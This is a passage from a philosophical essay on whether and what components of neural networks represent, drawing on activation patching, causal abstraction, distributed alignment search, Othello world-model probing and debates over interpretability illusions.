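Zhang and Nanda tested how far such results depend on the comparison. They used the same model and task but changed only the second "John", and they did this in two ways. In one, they replaced it with "Mary", so that the right answer became "John". In the other, they added large random noise to the numbers that encode the word. They then ran the model on the altered sentence, restored one head's original output at a time, and recorded which heads had unusually large effects on the probability of the original answer. This is how many of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified each method found:

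| Type of head | Replacing the name | Adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Heads that steer the name movers away from John | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate-token heads, which detect repetition | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction heads, which detect it another way | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Negative name movers, which lower the right name's score | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Adding noise also made one head look harmful that, according to Wang and colleagues, helps the model with the task.

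Zhang and Nanda found a similar discrepancy in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts for the model to complete, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Kevin Meng and colleagues had argued in 2022, from experiments with noise, that early and middle MLP layers are mainly responsible for recalling such facts. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise. When they used the other subject in each pair as the foil, the peak was no longer obvious, and the peak with noise was two to five times as high.

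Noise is arguably a bad foil because it changes too much. On ordinary sentences, the name movers give 58% of their attention to Mary. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes them attend to John instead. With noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other, and restoring the four steering heads no longer makes them work normally. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise, which is unlike anything in the model's training data, breaks the mechanism as well as removing information. In Lipton's terms, the name movers should work equally well in both cases, so that their condition drops out of the explanation, but with noise they don't. Zhang and Nanda recommend using a similar word instead whenever possible, but they do not claim that the results with noise are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks, similar words rather than noise gave the sharper peaks.

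Even without noise, the results depend on which word we change. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every method found all three name movers. They suggest that changing the first two names shows where the model processes the names themselves, while changing the second "John" traces information about which name is the answer or where that name appears. Joshi and colleagues give the same caution about circuits as they do about refusal, which is that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that particular ablation, not that the behaviour has a unique location.

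### Does reference depend on what we ask?

These results pose a serious problem for defining reference by contrastive explanation. If a component refers to something because of its role in explaining success, and the foil determines which components explain success, then what a component refers to seems to depend on which question somebody asks. The gain would be a candidate for reference when we compared the network with a broken copy, but not when we compared Oslo with Lima.

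Explanations can depend on questions in this way without becoming subjective. In Lipton's example, a peasant blames the drought for a famine in India, and an official at the World Health Organization blames the lack of food stores. Both can be right, because the peasant is explaining why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official why it is in India rather than elsewhere. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) goes further and argues against the popular view that whether an explanation is true depends on a contrast and a standard of relevance supplied by the context. Even if the paper is right, we can state the foil in the question, and the two questions about the gain still have different answers.

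Reference is different because we don't expect it to change with the question being asked. Some philosophers, such as Frances Egan, accept that content depends partly on the purposes of whoever is explaining. Anyone who wants content to depend only on the network and its surroundings needs a non-arbitrary way to choose the foil.

It seems natural to choose the foil by looking at the task. The hemisphere network's task is to give different answers for northern and southern cities, so the foil for a northern city should be a southern one. A copy with a gain of 0 is not a suitable foil because it is not a city. This gives the right result for both versions of the gain. But we also need to know what the task is, and GPT-2's designers did not build it to identify indirect objects. Wang and colleagues chose that task because it is simple and linguistically meaningful. If the task were to predict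 a name rather than some other kind of word, a head that raises the scores of all names would become important. Even with the task fixed, we can change either the second "John" or the first two names, and we identify different heads depending on which we change.

Training might provide a foil that does not depend on researchers' interests. In teleosemantics, we compare the signals a system actually uses with the conditions in which responses to them succeeded. For TaxiGPT, we would compare T with the other intersections in its training data, because different moves led to success at different intersections. This would exclude noise and other inputs the network never encountered.

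However, training also depends on comparisons between networks. Each training step calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If a network's gain starts out too small, this procedure will increase it. The gain then has its final value because that value led to better results than nearby ones, and the foil is a network with a different gain. Some training methods compare networks that differ more. Dropout, for instance, sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so that the network learns to work without them. Training therefore involves both kinds of foil, and we need some other reason to use only the comparisons between inputs.

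The best reason for using other inputs as foils seems to be that a representation has to vary with what it represents, which is also why constant conditions were excluded from the content of $u_T$. The original gain never varies within a single trained network, so it cannot represent the difference between Oslo and Lima. It varies only from one network to another, and the network is not responding to that variation when it answers a question about Oslo. But contrast does not solve the problem of background conditions by itself, because the requirement of information excludes the constant gain and patching excludes the gain that varies.

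We still have to choose among inputs, and using many foils helps. Pairing each of 100 northern cities with each of 100 southern cities gives 10,000 pairs. Replacing the northern city's $h$ with its southern partner's changes the answer in every pair, while replacing its gain never does, so the result doesn't depend on which pair we choose.

In language models, different foils often give different results. Requiring a component to affect the output for every foil would be too strict. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they missed most of the name movers, even though those components do copy names. Going with the majority of foils wouldn't work either, because a researcher can produce as many foils of one kind as she likes.

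It makes more sense to look at which changes affect a component and which do not. For example, the effect of patching the heads that detect repetition depended a lot on where the repeated name was and very little on which name it was. We learn more about what these heads represent from both results than from either alone. The overall pattern doesn't depend on our questions, although our interests affect which parts of it we investigate. A component's reference could therefore depend on this pattern without depending on what we ask.

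Comparing pairs of inputs can distinguish two things only if they sometimes vary separately. Joshi and colleagues point out that we cannot test whether a model treats the sentiment of a text independently of its topic unless one changes without the other. In TaxiGPT's rides, the street corner and the node of the street graph never vary separately, so no foil chosen from those rides can determine which of the two $u_T$ refers to.

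## Interventions that test which component makes the difference

When we patched the hemisphere network, changing $h$ reversed its answer about Oslo, while a slight change to the gain did not affect the answer. The philosopher James Woodward built a general theory of explanation around experiments like this. According to his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, $X$ helps to explain $Y$ if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changed $X$ would also change $Y$. An intervention sets $X$ from outside, overriding whatever normally controls it, and affects $Y$ only through $X$. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand would not cause one, so the barometer does not explain the storm.

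*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* applies this approach to what networks compute. The approach suits networks well because researchers can set almost any activation to any value and let the rest of the network run as usual.

However, the approach still counts background conditions as explanatory. Oxygen helps explain a fire, and the gain helps explain the hemisphere network's answers, because removing either would change the outcome. Woodward accepts this, but in later work he proposed that we can still rank causes by how stable, proportional and specific their influence is.

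A cause has a stable influence if its effect stays the same when other conditions change. Setting $h$ to $+1$ makes the network answer "north" for every city, whereas raising the gain from 0 to 1 makes it answer "north" for Oslo and "south" for Lima. So $h$ has the more stable influence on the answer. But the ranking reverses if we want to explain why the network answers *correctly*. Raising the gain from 0 to 1 makes the network reliable about every city, while setting $h$ to $+1$ makes it right about Oslo and wrong about Lima. This is awkward for anyone who wants to base reference on the explanation of success, because the gain is the most stable cause of success.

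Proportionality concerns how much detail an explanation includes. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. It pecks because the thing is red, and the specific shade makes no difference. Proportionality gives us a reason, which Lipton's account lacked, to describe Oslo's gain as positive rather than as 1.1. But a positive gain is still a proportional explanation of why the network answers instead of guessing.

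Specificity looks more promising. A radio's power switch and its tuning dial both affect what we hear, but the switch only determines whether we hear anything, while each position of the dial gives us a different station. The gain seems to be like the switch and $h$ like the dial.

### Measuring specificity

Paul Griffiths and colleagues turned this idea into a measure in 2015. The specificity of a cause $C$ for an effect $E$ is the information that our interventions on $C$ carry about $E$:

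$$I(\hat{C}; E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C}).$$

The hat shows that we set the value of $C$ ourselves and did not merely observe it. As before, $H$ is uncertainty in bits.

For a northern city, $h$ and the gain are both 1. If we set $h$ to $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, the network answers "south" or "north" equally often, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its answer. Knowing which value we chose removes all of this uncertainty, so the specificity of $h$ is 1 bit.

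Next, we leave $h$ alone and set the gain to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network always answers "north" when the gain is 1 and guesses when it is 0, so it answers "north" three quarters of the time overall, and the initial uncertainty about its answer is 0.81 bits. Once we know the gain, the remaining uncertainty is zero if the gain is 1 and one bit if it is 0, which averages to 0.5 bits. The specificity of the gain is therefore $0.81 - 0.5 = 0.31$ bits.

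So far the measure agrees with the comparison to a radio. But we can also set the gain to $-1$, which reverses the network's answer just as setting $h$ to $-1$ does.

| Component | Values we set, with equal probability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | $-1$ or $+1$ | 1 bit |
| Gain | 0 or 1 | 0.31 bits |
| Gain | $-1$ or $+1$ | 1 bit |
| Gain | 1 only | 0 bits |

The gain can score the same as $h$, far below it, or zero, depending on which interventions we include. We therefore need a rule for choosing interventions before we can use the measure to rank the two components.

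### Which interventions should count?

One rule is to make every possible value equally likely. This is reasonable when a cause has few possible values, but an activation can be almost any number, so we would have to choose a range. If we let the gain vary between 0 and 2, the answer never changes and the specificity is zero. If we let it vary between $-1$ and 3, the gain is negative a quarter of the time, which gives 0.81 bits. Between $-1$ and 1, we get the tie again.

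We could instead use only the values needed to test a particular hypothesis. If we think $h$ stands for the hemisphere, we set it to the values that are supposed to mean "north" and "south". But someone who thought that the gain stood for the hemisphere could choose $-1$ and $+1$ for the same reason, and their hypothesis would pass.

A better rule is to use the values that a component takes when the trained network processes the inputs in its task, weighted by how often each value occurs. The constant gain then scores zero. So does the gain that is 1.1 for northern cities and 0.9 for southern ones, because neither value changes the answer. $h$ still scores 1 bit when half the cities are northern. If 90% of them are, its score falls to 0.47 bits, which is still higher than the score of either gain.

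This rule has the same justification as using other inputs as foils. The attribution therefore depends mostly on the requirement that a representation vary with what it represents, and the measure adds only how much difference that variation makes. The rule also does not keep the whole network in a natural state. Giving Oslo a gain of 0.9 combines two values that never occur together, and in a larger network such combinations might disrupt the later layers much as random noise does.

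Specificity also does not determine what a component is about. Imagine a version of the network that sometimes receives an instruction to give the opposite answer, and whose gain is $-1$ when it does. The gain now takes both values naturally, and if the instruction comes half the time, it scores 1 bit, as high as $h$. This seems right, because the gain now plausibly represents the instruction. But we could not tell from the score alone that it represents the instruction rather than the hemisphere. To find out, we have to change the city and the instruction separately.

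### Harding's three tests

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* combines interventions with probes to test claims about specific properties. Her three criteria, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopted, are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. She offers them as building blocks that different theories can share, not as a strict definition.

Harding tests for information by asking whether a probe can learn to predict the property on new inputs. The better it predicts, the more information the activations must carry. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws on this connection and observes that if representing only required carrying information, nothing in particular would prevent language models from representing the world. Harding requires more than carrying information for something to count as a representation.

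We can test whether a network uses information about a property by removing that information and seeing whether the network does worse. It is hard to remove only that information, because the same activations usually carry information about many properties. Harding therefore uses probes to check the removal. The removal must make the successful probes for the property less certain, or at least those simple enough to resemble what the later layers might compute, and it must leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

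The output must also get worse in the way we would expect from losing the information we removed. Suppose a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes these to 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using the information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, that is not evidence, even if the output is worse by the standard of the task, because the singular verb is still far more probable than the plural.

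These conditions deal well with the gain that varies between 0.9 and 1.1. Setting this gain to 0 ruins the network's performance, but it makes a linear probe more confident that the city is southern, because 0 is even lower than the southern value of 0.9. So this intervention does not count as removing the information about the hemisphere, and the damage is not evidence that the network uses it. Setting the gain to 1 leaves the probe undecided and the network's answers unchanged, whereas setting $h$ to 0 leaves a probe of $h$ undecided and makes the network guess.

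Harding reverses the procedure to test for misrepresentation. She imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT having represented "waltzes" as a verb. We can test this explanation by changing the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the explanation passes the test. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues made TaxiGPT's illegal moves less likely by removing the wrong intersection's contribution.

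No experiment can satisfy these conditions perfectly, because nobody can train every suitable probe or control for every other property. Harding treats the conditions as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. She also allows that when two properties are closely correlated in the training data, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

### Does a representation have to be able to go wrong?

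Yetman rejects the third criterion, mainly because the upside-down map explains why its user reliably gets lost even though nothing on it is wrong. He also points out that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false. Finally, he objects to tying representation to one task, since a map of Toronto should help to explain trips between any two places in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

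The upside-down map is compatible with Harding's criterion, which requires only that errors be possible in principle. The map could have shown a street in the wrong place. Her notion of error depends on how the rest of the system treats the input. An incorrect representation leads it to process the input as if the input had a property that it lacks, and this "typically – though not always" makes performance worse. The example is more of a problem for her test, because correcting a misplaced street might not bring someone reading the map upside down any closer to his destination, and we would then miss the error. The test therefore works only when the rest of the system uses the property competently.

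The argument from knowledge seems weaker. Knowledge cannot be false, but a belief that amounts to knowledge could have been false, and then it would not have been knowledge. Similarly, a direction that is active only when it should be could have been active at the wrong time.

Yetman's argument about tasks is stronger, because a component that helps with only one narrow task might be doing something much simpler than representing a city. Harding treats representation as relative to a task, partly to avoid the debate about whether language models' states have meaning independently of our interpretations. We can answer Yetman by running Harding's tests on several tasks that involve the same property.

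### Matching a network to an algorithm

Harding's tests concern one property at a time, whereas an explanation of how a network succeeds usually involves several steps. Causal abstraction tests all of them together. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and a mapping from its variables to parts of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a part of the network always has the same result, once translated, as intervening on the matching variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* expresses this as

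$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left, we make an intervention $i$ on the network $L$, run it, and use $\tau$ to translate its state into values of the algorithm's variables. On the right, we use $\omega$ to translate the intervention itself, then run the algorithm $H$. The two results must agree for every intervention we allow.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with an algorithm that takes four binary digits. $B_1$ is 1 if the first two digits match, and 0 otherwise. $B_2$ does the same for the other two. The output is 1 if $B_1$ equals $B_2$, and a small network computes the same function. Two of its units are zero when the first two digits match, and exactly one is active when the digits differ, so this pair corresponds to $B_1$. Another pair corresponds to $B_2$. The next layer has four units that correspond to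 nothing in the algorithm, which is allowed because an abstraction can leave out detail.

To test the mapping, we run the network on a base input and replace the values of the first pair of units with the values they take on a source input. Suppose the base is 0010 and the source is 1011.

| Run | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 0010 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source, 1011 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with the source's $B_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

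The output is 0 for both inputs, but the algorithm predicts that it will be 1 after the swap. Because neither input produces 1 on its own, this is a more demanding test than ordinary patching, whose results often show only that the output moved towards the source's output.

Real networks rarely pass every such test, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A high accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the proposed algorithm for the hemisphere network identifies the city's hemisphere and then names it. Suppose also that we wrongly match the algorithm's hemisphere variable to the constant gain. Swapping the gain never changes an answer, so the network matches the algorithm whenever the base and source cities are in the same hemisphere. The accuracy is therefore 50% if half the cities are northern,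 and 82% if 90% of them are. If we use only pairs from different hemispheres, the gain scores 0% and $h$ scores 100%.

Causal abstraction also offers a way to treat background conditions such as the gain. The algorithm has no variable for the gain because it leaves out the machinery that takes the network from one variable to the next, and the gain is part of that machinery. Someone could add a variable for whether the network is switched on and match it to the gain, but swaps between inputs would never change its value, so they would provide no evidence for adding it.

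### Searching for a direction

These tests assume that we know which part of the network to swap, but networks often spread a variable over many units. Suppose the hemisphere network had two units, one containing the gain plus $h$ and the other the gain minus $h$. Their values would be 2 and 0 for a northern city, and 0 and 2 for a southern city. If we replace either unit's value for Oslo with its value for Lima, the two units have equal values, so $h$ becomes 0 and the network guesses. Neither unit passes the test, although the network represents the hemisphere as well as before.

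Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in 2023 to deal with this. It works as follows.

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm, then chooses a layer of the network and how many dimensions each variable may occupy there.
2. The search starts with a guess about which directions in the layer correspond to a variable.
3. It runs the network on a base and a source input and replaces only the part of the base's activations that lies along those directions:

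$$a' = a_{\text{base}} + P(a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}}).$$

4. It runs the rest of the network on $a'$ and compares the output with what the algorithm predicts for the same swap.
5. It adjusts the directions to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeats this for many pairs.
6. The researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on pairs that the search did not use.

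In step 3, $P$ picks out the part of a point that lies along the chosen directions. For the two-unit network, the search should find the direction along which one unit rises as the other falls. Replacing Oslo's position along that direction with Lima's changes the units' values from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2, and the answer becomes "south".

The method searches for whatever makes the algorithm fit, so it is more likely than a test of a single unit to find a fit by chance, and several mappings may succeed. A successful mapping shows what role a direction plays, but not what to call it. We chose the label "hemisphere", and the equation would still hold if we had called the variable $B_1$.

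### Reading an Othello board from a network

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received lists of moves, such as "F4, D6", but not the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

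To test whether the network had memorised sequences of moves, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on ordinary games. Yetman argues that this makes it implausible that the network is a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and outputs. Some positions from the excluded games may still have appeared in training, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

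Next, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each tile to predict whether it was empty, black or white. When the probes were small neural networks, their error rate was 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of at least 25% on an untrained network. Since an untrained network should also preserve traces of the moves, this suggests that the probes' accuracy on the trained network didn't come just from computing the board from those traces. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, even on the trained network.

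Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the accuracy of linear probes depended on the labels. Linear probes that predicted whether an Othello disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for linear probes that predicted whether it was black or white.

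This affects what the directions refer to, because the players alternate and a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A researcher who considered only colours would have misdescribed the content of these directions or concluded that the network had no simple directions for the discs. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching players each turn, which fits the "mine" and "yours" labels.

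### Changing the board

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues took a partly played game, chose one tile, and altered the activations until the probe reported a different disc there. When they changed only one layer, the next layer could restore the original disc, as happened in one game they illustrate, so they repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

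Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. Li and colleagues took the network's top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. As a baseline, they compared the unedited network's predictions with the legal moves on the same edited board. In half of their 2,000 cases, no legal sequence of moves could have produced the edited board.

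Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at a given tile to the activations at every layer. They also found directions for whether the last move had flipped a disc, and tried subtracting them.

| Edit | Average errors without it | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change one disc, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change one disc, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
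| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: subtract "flipped" | 1.69 | 0.49 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the network ignores the information the probes found. They also distinguish the directions from background conditions. Removing the network's rescaling step would presumably make its moves worse, but there is no reason to expect the new moves to be exactly the legal ones on some other board.

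The directions can't simply promote a fixed list of moves, either. Nanda and colleagues added the same direction for a given tile whatever the rest of the board looked like, yet which moves become legal when a tile changes owner depends on the surrounding discs. The results for unreachable boards also show that the network can combine discs in arrangements absent from its training games, so it is not retrieving moves stored for whole boards.

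Li and colleagues aimed to change the probe's output for only one tile, which controls for the other 63, but they did not control for every other property, which Harding's ideal requires, so some alternatives remain. Their edits also create errors and do not repair any. It would be useful to try Harding's third test on the version of the network that they trained on all or most of about 140,000 championship games, because it made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. If correcting its representation of the board made those predictions legal, we could explain its natural failures as well as its successes.

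### Does the board explain every move?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account of the network, in which it first updates its representation of the board and then uses that representation to find the legal moves. On Shea's theory, this order would be a reason to say the directions represent discs and not just sets of legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board. This remained true when they required the probes to read only 90% of the board, or only the tiles that make each move legal. They suggest that late in the game, when most empty tiles are legal moves, the network may use shortcuts that do not need the whole board. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked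 late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. So the network still uses the board there, even if its early predictions of the legal moves do not depend on it. A successful edit shows that a component can make the difference to a move, but not that the network would have failed without it.

Other researchers have found similar representations in different networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a single-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models on Othello. When trained on all the random games, each model made fewer than 0.1% illegal predictions when predicting one move, but between 2.8% and 6.2% when predicting two in a row. Because probes can pick up spurious correlations, Yuan and Søgaard instead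 tested whether they could map one model's activations onto another's, and found a close match. They consider this stronger evidence for a representation of the board. That is unclear, since they compared the models' final layers, which might match simply because the models were about to predict the same moves.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) provide a better test of whether the directions depend on the details of one game by training each network on two games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions from probes of ordinary Othello changed the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as effectively as that game's own directions. In another experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the tile names scrambled. The two sets of directions were no more alike than random ones, with a similarity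 of about 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated the same way. This makes it unlikely that the directions merely record which move names tend to occur together.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the Othello evidence shows more than a correlation that only researchers can exploit. It objects to Andrew Ng's 2023 argument from this evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. The experiments support that claim if "understanding" just means using a representation of the board to predict moves. If it means more, the claim needs further argument, which calling the representation a "world model" does not provide. The experiments also leave open whether the board is a thing in the world, since a program generated the games and nobody placed any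 discs.

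## When different components pass the same interventions

Li et al. and Nanda et al. used different edits to change a disc on the Othello network's board. Both edits worked, but they may have changed different states inside the network. To learn from such an edit which states represented the disc, we need to know that it would have failed on states that represented nothing, and whether it could also fail on a component that does represent something.

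### A patch that switches on an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a direction can change a network's output even if the network does not normally use that direction. We can adapt their simplest example to a hemisphere network with three units:

- $a$ is $+1$ for northern cities and $-1$ for southern ones, but no later part of the network reads it.
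- $b$ is 0 for every city, although the output would change a lot if $b$ did.
- $c$ is also $+1$ or $-1$, and it normally determines the answer.

The output is $2b + c$, and the network answers "north" if this is positive.

If we treat $a$ and $b$ as coordinates on a plane, Oslo is at $(1, 0)$ and Lima is at $(-1, 0)$. Now we patch Oslo along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. This means moving Oslo until it is as far along the diagonal as Lima is, without changing its position at right angles to the diagonal. Oslo starts at $1/\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal and Lima is at $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so we move Oslo back by $\sqrt{2}$:

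$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1).$$

Unit $b$ is now $-1$, a value it never has when the network runs normally.

| What we patch from Lima into Oslo | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (north) |
| $a$ | $-1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 (north) |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (north) |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | $-1$ | $-1$ (south) |
| The diagonal of $a$ and $b$ | 0 | $-1$ | 1 | $-1$ (south) |

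Patching the diagonal has the same effect on the answer as patching $c$. But the diagonal correlates with the hemisphere only because of $a$, which is disconnected from the output, and it affects the output only because of $b$, which is dormant. The gain that varied between 0.9 and 1.1 also combined information about the hemisphere with an unrelated influence on the answer. Patching revealed this problem with the gain, but patching the diagonal creates the connection between the information and the answer.

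Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that records whether Mary or John comes first in the sentence. They searched the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP, which seems to contribute little to the task, and the running total to which all the layers add their results, just after layer 8. The MLP turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space cannot affect anything later.

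The effect of each patch is the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | In the MLP layer | In the running total |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | $-8$% | 123.6% |

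The running total counts only the name movers as later components. The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect without the part that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole layer even makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. The directions were tested on new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular sentences does not explain their effects. A direction with an even stronger effect was found after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the layer has learned.

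Searches for where a model stores facts have the same problem. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of those directions. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in 2023 by changing layers that did not seem to store them.

The edit that moved TaxiGPT's taxi from X to T is less vulnerable to this problem because Beckmann and colleagues computed their directions from average activations rather than searching for directions that worked. A dormant unit has the same average activation at X as at T, so it contributes nothing to the difference between the two averages.

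### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how networks actually represent things.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that directions that are plainly not illusory also fail the test for the illusion. In the example with three units, the output depends only on $2b + c$, so only part of the direction $c$ lies along the direction that affects the output. Patching with that part alone, as Wu and colleagues do, has only 20% of the effect of patching with all of $c$. For Oslo, the output would fall from 1 to 0.6, and the answer would still be "north". So $c$ fails the test, although it is the unit that normally carries the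 signal.

However, this result depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues use only the part of $c$ that affects the output, and they leave it shorter than $c$, whereas the standard patching formula requires a vector of length one. At length one, the patch replaces the whole of $2b + c$ with Lima's value and the answer becomes "south", so $c$ passes. But the diagonal also passes, because the part of it that affects the output points in the same direction. The test therefore cannot distinguish $c$ from the diagonal in this small network. It may still work in GPT-2, where an MLP layer has 768 outputs instead of one.

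Wu and colleagues also doubt the experimental evidence. Patching the direction in the MLP layer changed which name GPT-2 preferred in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the running total, and they conclude that the search found nothing in the MLP layer. They add that Makelov and colleagues' measure would count a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% as a reduction of about 50%, even though the model's answer would not change. Makelov and colleagues argue in defense of the measure that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts seems stronger. Each search used a single pair of facts for both training and testing, so it might have found only a way to make the model give the other fact's answer.

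The two groups agree on where the order of the names matters most. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching the running total changed the model's answer in about 70% of cases, while patching the MLP layer changed it in only 4%. They also found that information about the order of the names is spread across attention heads. Patching a direction in any single head of the relevant layer had no effect on the answers, and patching the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20% of them. The vehicle may therefore be the sum of what many heads contribute.

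Makelov and colleagues admit that the true explanation of a network's behaviour is hard to define. If we rotate the axes of their small network, the diagonal takes over the role of $c$. The MLP layer might also contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel out. They consider this unlikely because every MLP layer between two communicating components probably contains such a direction, and it would be surprising if all these layers were involved in the task.

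The MLP direction is a poor candidate for reference, whether or not "illusion" is the right word. If a component refers to something because its correlation with that thing explains the network's success, the correlation has to make a difference when the network runs normally. The MLP direction's correlation with the order of the names seems to make hardly any difference until a researcher patches the direction. That is a reason to exclude it even if we accept that a network can have several vehicles for the order of the names.

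### Mappings that fit almost any network

Distributed alignment search looks for linear directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated mappings. We can translate a layer's activations into new variables by any reversible function, swap one of the new variables between two inputs, and translate the result back into activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit on the function, a network matches every algorithm for its task on all such swaps, given five assumptions:

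1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for an untrained transformer if we ignore rounding.

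Roughly, the second assumption means that each pattern of activations identifies its input, so the mapping can match the pattern to the values that any algorithm's variables would take on that input. The third means that the mapping can translate each swapped combination into activations that produce the algorithm's output for that combination.

Philosophers have worried about this kind of result for decades. John Searle argued in 1992 that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the right structure. David Chalmers replied that a system runs a program only if the causal relations among its parts also mirror the program's. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that even this requirement excludes very little if we can define the parts however we like.

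Their experiments show that researchers can find such mappings in practice. They trained a small network on a version of the matching task in which each of the four items was a list of four numbers. With linear mappings, the match to the algorithm that makes two separate comparisons was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network represented the results of the comparisons. With nonlinear mappings, the match was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex mapping also reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on networks with random weights.

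They then turned to sentences about pairs of people, such as Mary and John, using language models from the Pythia family. The algorithm first identifies which of two possible orders the names are in and then chooses a name. Using nonlinear mappings, they matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the algorithm matched it nearly perfectly from the start. These results go beyond the theorem, since the untrained models do not satisfy the fifth assumption.

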